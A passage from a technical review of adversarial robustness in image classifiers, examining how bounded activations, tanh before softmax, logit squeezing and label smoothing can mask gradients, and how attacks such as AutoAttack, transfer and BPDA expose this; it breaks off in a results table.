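Tuna and colleagues blocked both routes by putting a sigmoid or tanh between the last layer and the softmax. The tanh version computes tanh(v/T) during training and tanh(v) at test time, where v is a pre-logit and T is 20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. If training with T = 20 brings the output for the correct class to 0.9, the pre-logit must be about 29. Without the temperature, the slope of tanh at that point is about 10⁻²⁵, which the computer rounds to zero. This slope multiplies the gradient for every class, so targeted attacks fail as well. With ten classes, the tanh version gives almost every image the same top probability, about 0.45, because the correct class has a logit near 1 and the others near −1.

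They tested these networks with FGSM, a 20-step version of PGD without a random start, targeted versions of both, the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 6/255, the 20-step attack fooled the ordinary network on 96.8% of the images it had classified correctly, but fooled the tanh network on only 1.1%. The tanh network's accuracy on clean images was 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary network.

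All these attacks use gradients, which the defence is designed to remove. Tuna and colleagues mention Square Attack, which needs no gradients and can break defences that mask them, but they didn't run it. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole network but attacks it without modifying it.

An attacker with that knowledge can restore the training temperature. Because tanh is an increasing function and the network applies the same tanh to every pre-logit, tanh(v/50), tanh(v) and v all put the classes in the same order, except where rounding creates ties. The network with its training temperature therefore makes the same decisions as the defended one, so adversarial images for either network also work on the other. It also has useful gradients, since training could not have worked without them. This copy is exact, whereas Brendel and Bethge's gentler copy was only an approximation, because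 changing the gain inside a network also alters what later layers receive.

Training through a tanh may still have produced weights somewhat more robust than ordinary ones. We can't tell from the published attacks, because they would have failed whether or not the weights were more robust.

### Warning signs in the results

Gradient masking often leaves signs in an evaluation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six completely and one partially. Saturated networks have what they call shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, sometimes because of numerical instability. Other defences made the gradient random, or made it vanish or explode over a very long chain of computations.

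Their five signs of trouble include failing the two budget tests from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, along with these:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks miss.

Two of the five signs appear in Tuna and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10 at 6/255, FGSM fooled the sigmoid version on 4.0% of images, while the 20-step attack fooled it on only 3.1%. Doubling the budget from 3/255 to 6/255 changed FGSM's success rate only from 4.07% to 4.04%. On MNIST, doubling the budget lowered the rate for the tanh version from 0.38% to 0.12%.

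A defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five signs, so passing the checklist doesn't prove that it is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

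### Attacks that get around a flat gradient

Running an attack for more steps is the easiest check, but it is the least useful one against a saturated network, because the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. Even with a working gradient, a high step count can make an attack look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few iterations. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.

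Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. Score-based attacks use the class scores, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted class. Square Attack is a score-based attack that makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring it closer to being misclassified. It can still work poorly against a strongly saturated output, because small changes to the image don't affect scores that the computer has rounded to 1 and −1. A decision-based attack doesn't need those scores, but it usually needs many more queries.

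In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on a different network and tries them on the defended one. Such an attack revealed a weakness in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its creators had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with full access to the network. Images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%. Full access should never weaken an attacker, so Athalye and colleagues took the difference as evidence of masking. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

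A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a network is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Attacks transfer far better from a nearly identical network with a better gradient, such as Brendel and Bethge's copy with a lower gain.

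Athalye and colleagues developed a general method of this kind, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network unchanged to get its output but, when computing the gradient, replaces the layer that obstructs it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Even an ordinary network's gradient can make an attack slightly weaker than it could be. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) attacked a standard ReLU network on ImageNet with a single step and a maximum change of 4 brightness levels. When they used a smooth approximation of ReLU only to compute the gradient, accuracy under attack fell from 16.9% to 12.9%.

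An attack adapted to the defence is the most demanding check. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they studied from leading conferences, even though the defences' creators had tested almost all of them with some form of adapted attack. Often the creators had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but makes the computed gradient unstable. Removing that step broke the defence. Like a tanh after the last layer, the step doesn't change which class has the highest score.

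Masking can cancel the benefit of adversarial training. If the attack used in training can't find adversarial images, the network never learns to resist them. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny input changes cause jumps in the output. The paper that introduced it reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

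### AutoAttack and its limits

Adapted attacks take expertise and time, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that Croce and Hein designed. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

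Their new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the effect of logit scale:

DLR = −(s_y − max s_i) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎).

In the DLR loss, the maximum is over the wrong classes, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR. The defence with oversized logits kept 79.7% with cross-entropy and 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

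Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that don't use randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them and came within 0.03 percentage points for the other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. AutoAttack's use of several kinds of attack mattered. For example, against a network whose activation keeps only the largest values, FAB found no adversarial examples and the cross-entropy attack left 40.0% accuracy, but Square Attack lowered accuracy to 20.4% and all the attacks together lowered it to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues' adapted attack lowered the accuracy of a network of the same type to nearly zero.

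Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. It can fail on its own if the network applies a tanh after the last layer. DLR ignores the scale of the logits, but its gradient still becomes zero at the tanh, as do the gradients for cross-entropy and FAB. The scores that Square Attack relies on may never change. Evaluators should therefore also run AutoAttack on the pre-logits, the values before the tanh, which give the same classes.

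The RobustBench ranking also allows for attacks stronger than AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) says that the ranking lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, the result of the most successful evaluation so far. The ranking covered more than 120 defences in 2022.

### The ranking depends on the attack

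Some researchers still use one-step attacks, as Khalid and Paaßen did in 2026. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) also chose simple attacks, along with small networks, to isolate the effects of training. Their results show that the choice of attack can easily reverse a ranking, even without masking. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, using no attack or one of three one-step attacks. Unlike FGSM, their ℓ∞ attack scales the gradient so that only the most affected pixel changes by the full ε and the others change less. Their ℓ2 attack scales the gradient to a chosen Euclidean length.

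The table gives accuracies in percent at the largest budgets, which were ε = 32/255 for FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack and a length of 2 for the ℓ2 attack.

| Attack used in training | Tested with FGSM | Tested with ℓ2 attack | Tested with ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 9.2 | 51.4 |
| FGSM | 53.3 | 38.9 | 75.6 |
| ℓ2 attack | 48.5 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.2 | 24.8 | 74.1 |

If each network faces only the attack it trained on, the ℓ∞-trained network looks best by more than 20 points, but under FGSM it is the worst of the three by almost 30. The attack it trained on is much easier to resist because, at the same ε, its perturbations have only about a quarter of the Euclidean length of FGSM's. The ranking of the other two networks also reverses between FGSM and the ℓ2 attack.

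Ismalej and colleagues propose measuring the network's internal representations alongside accuracy. One of their measures is the distance an attack moves an image's feature vector, divided by the typical distance between the vectors of two clean images. Shrinking all the features by the same factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so a bounded network doesn't score better just because its features are smaller. But the measure can't detect masking if the attack relies on the masked gradient. When FGSM returns the original image because the network is saturated, the feature vector doesn't move and the network appears perfectly stable.

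## Do bounded activations inside the network resist attacks?

The capped ReLU, the simplest bounded activation for hidden layers, adds almost no robustness against a strong attack. Two later designs, tent functions and tanh features, did much better in their original tests, but those tests used gradient attacks, which can fail when a flat activation blocks the gradient. The choice of activation clearly matters in adversarial training, but the evidence there favours smooth functions, most of which have no upper limit.

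### A cap on the ReLU

The bounded ReLU that Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed in 2017 is

f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t).

They advise matching the cap t to the range of the inputs, because a very low cap blocks the signal and a very high one has no effect. In their experiments, pixel values range from 0 to 1 and t = 1.

They argue that the cap stops a perturbation from accumulating over the layers. To support this, they compare upper limits on how far a perturbation Δx can move a network's output. With ordinary ReLUs, the limit is M‖Δx‖, where M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. With ReLUs capped at t, the limit is t‖**1**‖, where **1** is a vector of ones. For n units, this equals t√n in the Euclidean norm. They prefer the second limit because it is tighter when t is small enough and doesn't depend on the learned weights.

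However, the second limit only restricts the output's range, so it allows even a tiny input change to cause the largest possible move. With 100 units and t = 1, the limit is 10, while two vectors that each have a different single unit fully active are only 1.41 apart. For small perturbations, M‖Δx‖ is the tighter limit, and it holds with or without the cap because the cap never makes the slope steeper. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect the capped network to resist small changes better.

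The experiments were more encouraging at first. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.1. They used two designs, a plain convolutional network and a residual network, in which a shortcut carries an early layer's output past some of the later layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack for networks trained without noise.

| Network | ReLU | Bounded ReLU |
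|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Residual | 61.9 | 58.5 |

The cap raised accuracy under attack by 14 points in the plain network but lowered it by 3 in the residual one. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain, because adversarial images computed on the other networks did less damage to the capped plain network than images computed on that network itself. But FGSM is a weak attack, and the gain disappeared in the residual network, which adds shortcut connections, so it is hard to attribute to a general limit on accumulation.

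Their full defence combined the cap with Gaussian data augmentation, which added ten noisy copies of each training picture. Most of the benefit came from the noise. When they attacked noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks with images computed on an undefended residual network, the version without the cap did better under all five attacks, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. On MNIST, the two versions were within half a point under four attacks, and the uncapped one led 80.3% to 75.5% under the fifth, FGSM after a random step.

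They also measured how steeply the loss changes with the input, averaged over the MNIST test images. Noise training lowered this slope from 0.061 to 0.024, but adding the cap raised it to 0.075, higher than in the undefended network. The cap did help on one measure, the average size of the FGSM perturbation needed to change the predicted class, relative to the length of the image. This was 0.471 with noise training and the cap, 0.440 with noise training alone, and 0.202 with no defence.

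Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested the defence with their existing attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change that produces a chosen wrong class. They couldn't obtain the source code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. The attack needed no modification and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the change needed across 1,000 test images with randomly chosen target classes.

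| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

On its own, the cap increased the change an attacker had to make to an image by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10, while the noise increased it by 30% and 18%. Adding the cap to the noise made no useful difference. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that their defence would force attackers to make visible changes, but Carlini and Wagner found the adversarial images no easier to spot than those for an undefended network. They also note that adversarial training increases the required change by much more.

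### Tent activations

A capped ReLU still responds at full strength to an input far larger than any it met in training. Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, regard this as the real weakness. Their tent function is

f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|).

The activation peaks at δ when the input is 0 and falls to zero on both sides. With δ = 1, an input of 0.5 gives 0.5 and an input of 3 gives 0.

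Rozsa and Boult think of each unit as a small classifier that recognises a feature whenever its output is positive. With a ReLU, an attacker can keep strengthening the response by pushing the input further in the same direction, even far beyond the training data. With a tent, pushing too far switches the unit off. They formalise this as open space risk, which compares a unit's total response to inputs far from the training data with its total response to all inputs. They prove that the risk is infinite for the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, because even a bounded response adds up to infinity over an endless range of inputs. On this account, the designer must limit the range of inputs that produce any output, as well as the size of the output. They concede that finite weights and pixel values keep the risk finite in a real network.

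This may have little to do with adversarial images, which lie very close to clean ones. Rozsa and Boult reply that an adversarial image is far from the training images of the class the network assigns to it, but that is true of most misclassified images and doesn't show that the hidden units receive unusual inputs. They have some direct evidence that PGD pushed the inputs of the last two activation layers to larger values in an ordinary MNIST network and changed them less in a tent network. But a PGD attack that fails for lack of a gradient would also leave those inputs almost unchanged. And within its active range, a tent has a slope of 1 or −1, as steep as a ReLU, so narrowing the range doesn't limit how fast the output can change.

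Rozsa and Boult replaced each ReLU with a tent and normalised the tent's inputs to fall within its active range. The network learns one δ per layer, under a penalty that shrinks it. They compared tent networks trained only on clean images with adversarially trained ReLU networks. For attacks that accept a budget, it was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.032 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in percent for their best tent network on MNIST and their best large one on CIFAR-10. BIM is PGD without the random start, and the two CW attacks come from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

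| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, tents | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, tents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.2 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| FGSM | 96.1 | 87.6 | 65.0 | 83.6 |
| BIM | 91.5 | 88.4 | 51.6 | 84.7 |
| PGD | 91.5 | 88.4 | 51.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepFool | 2.1 | 92.9 | 9.8 | 83.4 |
| CW, ℓ2 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 17.9 | 23.7 |
| CW, ℓ∞ | 94.6 | 97.8 | 54.9 | 81.2 |
| Average of the six | 76.8 | 91.8 | 41.8 | 73.5 |

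The averages that Rozsa and Boult present as a new state of the art are misleading because they include DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack, which had no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can turn the picture into one from another class, so accuracy should be 0% for any network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on attacks against classifiers used in voting, takes a higher figure as a sign of gradient masking. DeepFool therefore worked on the adversarially trained network (2.1% accuracy) and failed on the tent network (92.9%). Without those two attacks, adversarial training has the higher average on MNIST, 93.4% to 90.5%.

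Tent networks still lead on CIFAR-10, by 83.5% to 55.7%, but the results again show signs of masking. PGD lowered the tent network's accuracy by less than one point, and single-step FGSM lowered it slightly more. With FGSM, BIM and PGD, images transferred from an ordinary ReLU network also reduced accuracy more than direct attacks did. On MNIST, transferred FGSM images cut the tent network's accuracy to 73.9%, compared with 87.6% for FGSM computed on the tent network itself.

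This is unsurprising because the tent's slope is exactly zero outside its active range, and a smaller δ puts more inputs there. When Rozsa and Boult increased the penalty on δ in the large CIFAR-10 network from 0.001 to 0.004, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 84.6%. Accuracy under transferred PGD images, which don't depend on the tents' own gradient, rose only from 80.8% to 83.9%. This doesn't prove that the gain under PGD was illusory, because the transferred images did little damage to begin with. An attacker could settle the question by computing the gradient with a wider, smoother bump in place of the tent. No such attack on tent networks seems to have been published, so their true robustness is unknown.

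### Tanh on the feature layer

In *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, Xu, Li and Yang (2020) bound only the last hidden layer. They pass the features through tanh before the final linear layer and penalize that layer's weights.

They argue that when the head has no bias, the class depends only on the feature vector's direction, so an attacker has to rotate the vector across a class boundary. For a picture of class i and a rival class j, the required rotation is 90° − θ, where θ is the angle between the feature vector and wᵢ − wⱼ, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This rotation doesn't depend on the feature vector's length, so lengthening the features to lower the training loss adds no robustness. Tanh limits this lengthening by keeping a vector of P features no longer than √P.

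The penalty discourages training from lengthening the weight vectors instead, and it also spreads the classes apart. The full loss is

cross-entropy + α‖WWᵀ − Σ‖,

where W holds one weight vector per row. The matrix Σ has s² on its diagonal and s²/(1 − K) everywhere else, for K classes. If the penalty reaches zero, every weight vector has length s and every pair is separated by the same angle, the widest that K vectors can all keep from one another. That angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Xu and colleagues set α = 100 and s = 0.1.

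Another advantage of tanh in this arrangement is that its features can be negative. ReLU features are never negative, so a class whose weights are all negative can never have a positive score. In an example from Xu and colleagues with three classes and two features, evenly spread weight vectors give one class only negative weights, and the network misclassifies every image of that class.

Xu and colleagues' argument is weakest where it calls angles and robustness "equivalent", because neither the tanh nor the penalty on the last layer controls how far a small change to the image can rotate the features.

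The reported results are unusually strong for a network trained without attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network scored 94.1% on clean images and 78.4% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Xu and colleagues compare this with published results of 87.3% and 47.0% for standard adversarial training, and 84.2% and 58.6% for MART, an improved version of it. On CIFAR-100, their network scored 73.8% on clean images and 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD.

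With a small four-layer network, which method was more robust depended on the dataset. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, adversarial training reached 96.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, compared with 81.9% for the tanh network. On CIFAR-10, the tanh network reached 57.1% under 20 steps, compared with 21.4% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was a poor benchmark on CIFAR-10, because its test accuracy under attack began to fall after a few passes through the data, but training ran for 400 passes.

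The most direct test of the bound kept the penalty and changed only the activation. Tanh did better than ReLU and two ReLU variants under PGD, and all four performed almost equally on clean images. This fits the argument about feature length, but it also fits gradient masking, since a saturated tanh weakens the gradient that PGD follows. If the small weights reach their target length, no logit in the wide network can exceed 0.1 × √640, or about 2.5. That keeps the softmax from saturating, but the tanh before it can still saturate and weaken the gradient.

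The other attacks don't settle the question, because DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the multi-target attack all use gradients too. The multi-target attack, which Tramèr and colleagues built to break a different defence, left the small tanh network with 64.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.2% after 100 steps of PGD. An attacker can't simply remove this tanh, as they could one placed after the last layer, because that would change the features' direction and some of the network's decisions. They would have to keep it when running the network and substitute a function that flattens less when computing the gradient. Xu and colleagues didn't try this, and they ran neither AutoAttack nor any attack that works without gradients.

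### Activations under adversarial training

Researchers who study activation functions in adversarial training have mostly looked at smoothness. In 2020, Xie and colleagues suspected that the ReLU's sudden change of slope at zero hampers both steps of training, computing the attacked images and updating the weights. They trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet against one-step attacks and tested it with 200 steps of PGD, at a maximum change of 4 brightness levels. With ReLUs, its accuracy under attack was 33.0%. When they kept the ReLUs but computed all gradients in training with softplus, a smooth approximation, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth functions raised it to between 38.7% and 42.3%. The best was SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid.

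None of these functions has an upper limit, but some have a lower one. ELU and CELU both return x for positive inputs and level off at −α for very negative ones, so they have the same range for any given α. ELU has a kink at zero unless α = 1, while CELU is always smooth. With α = 2, the ELU network kept 33.2% accuracy under attack and the CELU network about 40.6%. Since the ranges were the same, only the shape of the curve could account for the difference.

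Xie and colleagues checked for masking by raising the maximum change to 16, and the attack then succeeded on every image. Their results on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, were less consistent. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. Both also had higher error on the training images, so the problem seems to have been the training.

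Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) partly explain this in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that an activation can be too gently curved as well as too sharp. They measure curvature by the largest second derivative, which is infinite for the ReLU because of its kink. For the softplus function (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx)), it is α/4, so α controls it directly. They adversarially trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with each function and ran AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows accuracies in percent and lists SiLU under its other name, Swish.

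| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2 | 51.4 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9 | 51.7 |
| Mish | 0.36 | 82.6 | 48.8 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5 | 48.1 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| Softplus, tuned | 7 | 86.7 | 54.6 |
| Swish, tuned | 7 | 87.2 | 54.8 |

The two Swish rows are the most informative because they differ only in how sharply the same function bends. Tuning this gained 6.7 points. Across several training methods, two network designs and CIFAR-100, robustness peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10. Yu and colleagues suggest that a flatter function makes the network too close to linear to learn well, while a sharper one makes the loss too sensitive to small changes in the weights. They ran each setting once and measured this sensitivity on networks trained without attacks, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern. Curvature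 also doesn't explain why ELU did worse than Mish and Swish, which are flatter. Every function in the table is unbounded above.

Bounded functions have had less testing of this kind. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compares eleven activations for adversarial training, including HardTanh, which returns x between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. ReLU performed best in the comparison, which used FGSM, but CELU beat ReLU when PGD with many steps generated the adversarial images. HardTanh showed no advantage in the comparison, but FGSM is too weak to rank the activations reliably.

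Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, make the strongest recent claim that bounding activations improves robustness. Their activation is the same softplus function with its input clipped to the range from −γ/α to γ/α, so its output is at most slightly more than γ/α. They argue that this lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels, and should therefore help the network generalise to attacked images it hasn't seen. They report that the activation outperforms ReLU, GELU and Swish under AutoAttack after adversarial training.

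These experiments can't show that the bound was responsible, because they kept γ at about 66.7 and varied only α, which changes both the cap and the curvature. Raising α from 5 to 100 lowers the cap from about 13.3 to 0.67 and raises the largest second derivative from 1.25 to 25. The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with this one, defines the softplus function without the clip and credits the gains to curvature. Its comparison uses a curvature of 7, which corresponds to an α of 28 and would put the earlier paper's cap at about 2.4. Training that function with and without the cap, and running AutoAttack on both versions, would separate the two explanations.

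## Does keeping the logits small help?

Adversarially trained networks have much smaller logits than ordinary ones. Several groups have suggested that small logits themselves make a network robust, and have tried to get the same benefit with less computation by shrinking the logits instead of training on attacked images. The resulting networks often do well under standard PGD, but stronger attacks reduce their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to almost zero.

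Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, used a linear approximation to study what adversarial training changes. Suppose the correct class y leads a rival class j by s_y − s_j, where s stands for the logits. The smallest FGSM budget that closes this lead is about

ε ≈ (s_y − s_j) / ‖∇ₓs_y − ∇ₓs_j‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values over all pixels. The formula divides the margin by a slope, like the certificates discussed earlier, but it gives an estimate and not a guarantee. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and FGSM left 56.2%. Twenty steps of PGD left only 45.8%, so the formula overestimates robustness to stronger attacks.

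Adversarial training reduced both the lead and the slope, but it reduced the slope far more, so the network became more robust despite its smaller lead. Dividing all the logits by ten doesn't make the network more robust because it reduces both by the same factor, as shrinking the features does.

Small logits may simply be a by-product of adversarial training. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and a network makes many mistakes on attacked images. If half its predictions on them are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the right ones, its loss is lowest when it gives its chosen class a probability of 50%. With ten classes, the chosen class's logit needs to exceed each of the others by only 2.2. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, within a single adversarially trained network, a larger gap between the two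 highest logits is a strong sign that an image will withstand attack. Smaller logits are therefore associated with robustness across networks, but not across images within one network.

### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Two methods shrink the logits by changing the training loss. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced logit squeezing, which penalises the length of the logit vector. Kanai and colleagues write the loss as

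cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖s‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Label smoothing is an older technique that changes the targets. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, it asks for 1 − α for the correct class and α/(M − 1) for each of the others, where M is the number of classes.

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln((1 − α)(M − 1)/α), which is 4.4 for ten classes and α = 0.1. Smoothing fixes only the gaps between logits, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Squeezing also fixes the logits themselves, and none can exceed 1/λ in absolute value at the optimum. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the optimal logits are 1.34 for the correct class and −0.15 for each wrong one, which gives the correct class a probability of only 33%.

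Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much smoothing shrinks the logits on CIFAR-10. Without it, they ranged from about −5 to 15. At α = 0.9, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.7. (Fu and colleagues spread α over all ten classes, so the correct class still had a target of 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the others.)

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing helps because it reduces the difference between the gradients of the logits, which is the slope in the formula above. But smoothing also reduces the lead. In the MNIST networks of Shafahi and colleagues, the two effects cancelled out, and smoothing alone slightly reduced the estimated robustness. Forty steps of PGD at ε = 0.3 lowered the accuracy of these networks to 0%.

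The results improved greatly when Shafahi and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images. Under the same attack on MNIST, networks trained with noise alone were less than 12% accurate, while those trained with noise and either squeezing or smoothing were about 79% accurate, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with noise and squeezing did better than adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD, with 52.6% accuracy against 45.8%.

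### Why cross-entropy makes logits grow

Kanai and colleagues' first theorem is that at least one of the logits that minimise the training loss is infinite. The cross-entropy loss on an image is zero only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can achieve. Increasing the correct class's lead over every other class always reduces the loss. With ten classes, a lead of 5 gives a loss of 0.06, and a lead of 10 gives 0.0004. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves the equivalent result for the loss used in adversarial training, and shows that the optimal gaps between logits become finite when the targets are a teacher network's probabilities.

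It follows that the optimal logits have no finite Lipschitz constant if the training set contains at least two classes, because two images from different classes are a finite distance apart but their logits differ by an infinite amount. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the network is fragile, because the correct class's logit also exceeds the others by an infinite amount. Squeezing and smoothing make the optimal logits finite, which is necessary for a finite Lipschitz constant.

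Keeping the logits small is not sufficient, however, because the theorem concerns only the training images. Kanai and colleagues assume that identical images have identical labels, that the network can give each training image any logits, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss on every image. These assumptions don't cover test images or the space around each image, where adversarial examples lie. A network could have small logits on every training image while its output still changes as steeply as sin(1,000x) between those images. Real training also stops long before the logits become infinite, and weight decay keeps them smaller.

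The second theorem covers networks that apply γ · tanh or γ · sigmoid just before softmax. This bounds the logits, so the correct class can't reach a probability of 1, and raising its logit always lowers the loss. For tanh, the slope of the loss with respect to a pre-logit v is its slope with respect to the logit, multiplied by γ(1 − tanh²(v)). The slope with respect to the logit is never zero, and the tanh factor reaches zero only at infinite v. Training therefore still pushes the pre-logits towards infinity, even though the logits stay finite.

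Kanai and colleagues tested this by training 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with squeezing, smoothing or tanh, using eight settings of each. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, half the usual limit. Robust accuracy was almost zero once the average norm of the logits exceeded about seven. Networks with a tanh were vulnerable despite their small logits if their pre-logits were large. This makes sense because a tanh in this position doesn't change which class the network predicts. Tuna and colleagues' tanh networks had resisted PGD, probably because their gradients had vanished.

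### A bounded function with a peak

Kanai and colleagues concluded that the pre-logits must stay small as well. They designed the bounded logit function,

g(v) = 2(vσ(v) + σ(v) − vσ(v)²) − 1,

where σ is the sigmoid. Near zero it resembles tanh, but it peaks at about 1.20 when v is about 2.40 and then falls towards 1. For negative inputs it does the reverse, with a minimum of −1.20 at −2.40. The network multiplies g by a fixed constant γ and passes the result to softmax.

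Their third theorem shows that the loss is now lowest when the correct class has a pre-logit of 2.40 and every other class has one of −2.40, so both the logits and the pre-logits are finite at the minimum. As predicted, the largest pre-logits in the trained networks averaged about 2.4 whatever the value of γ. The designer has to fix γ in advance. When Kanai and colleagues let the network learn it, γ grew during training, the logits grew with it, and the gain in robustness disappeared.

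This design could easily mask gradients, because training moves the pre-logits to the points where the slope of g is zero. Just beyond the peak, the gradient points the wrong way. At v = 2.5 the slope is about −0.017, so an attack that follows the gradient to lower the correct logit will increase v. Increasing v can only reduce g from 1.20 to 1, which is not enough to change the class if the other classes remain near −1.20. The decision boundary might be close by in the opposite direction.

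Kanai and colleagues tested for this by replacing g with tanh in the trained networks and running PGD on the copies. Tanh has no peak, so its gradient always has the right sign, and the network trained without attacked images still had a clean accuracy of 94.58% after the replacement. The resulting adversarial images did more damage to the original networks than a direct attack did, but only for networks without adversarial training and at budgets above 10/255. They concluded that misleading gradients beyond the peak couldn't be the only source of the robustness. But the tanh copies also had small logits, so this test couldn't detect any masking that small logits cause on their own.

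### Targeted attacks remove the gain

Kanai and colleagues also ran Square Attack and SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the outputs at random nearby points. In an appendix, they add two of AutoAttack's components, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The table shows percent accuracy for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, without adversarial training.

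| Attack | No change | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded logit function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.3 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 23.4 |
| Square Attack | 0.3 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
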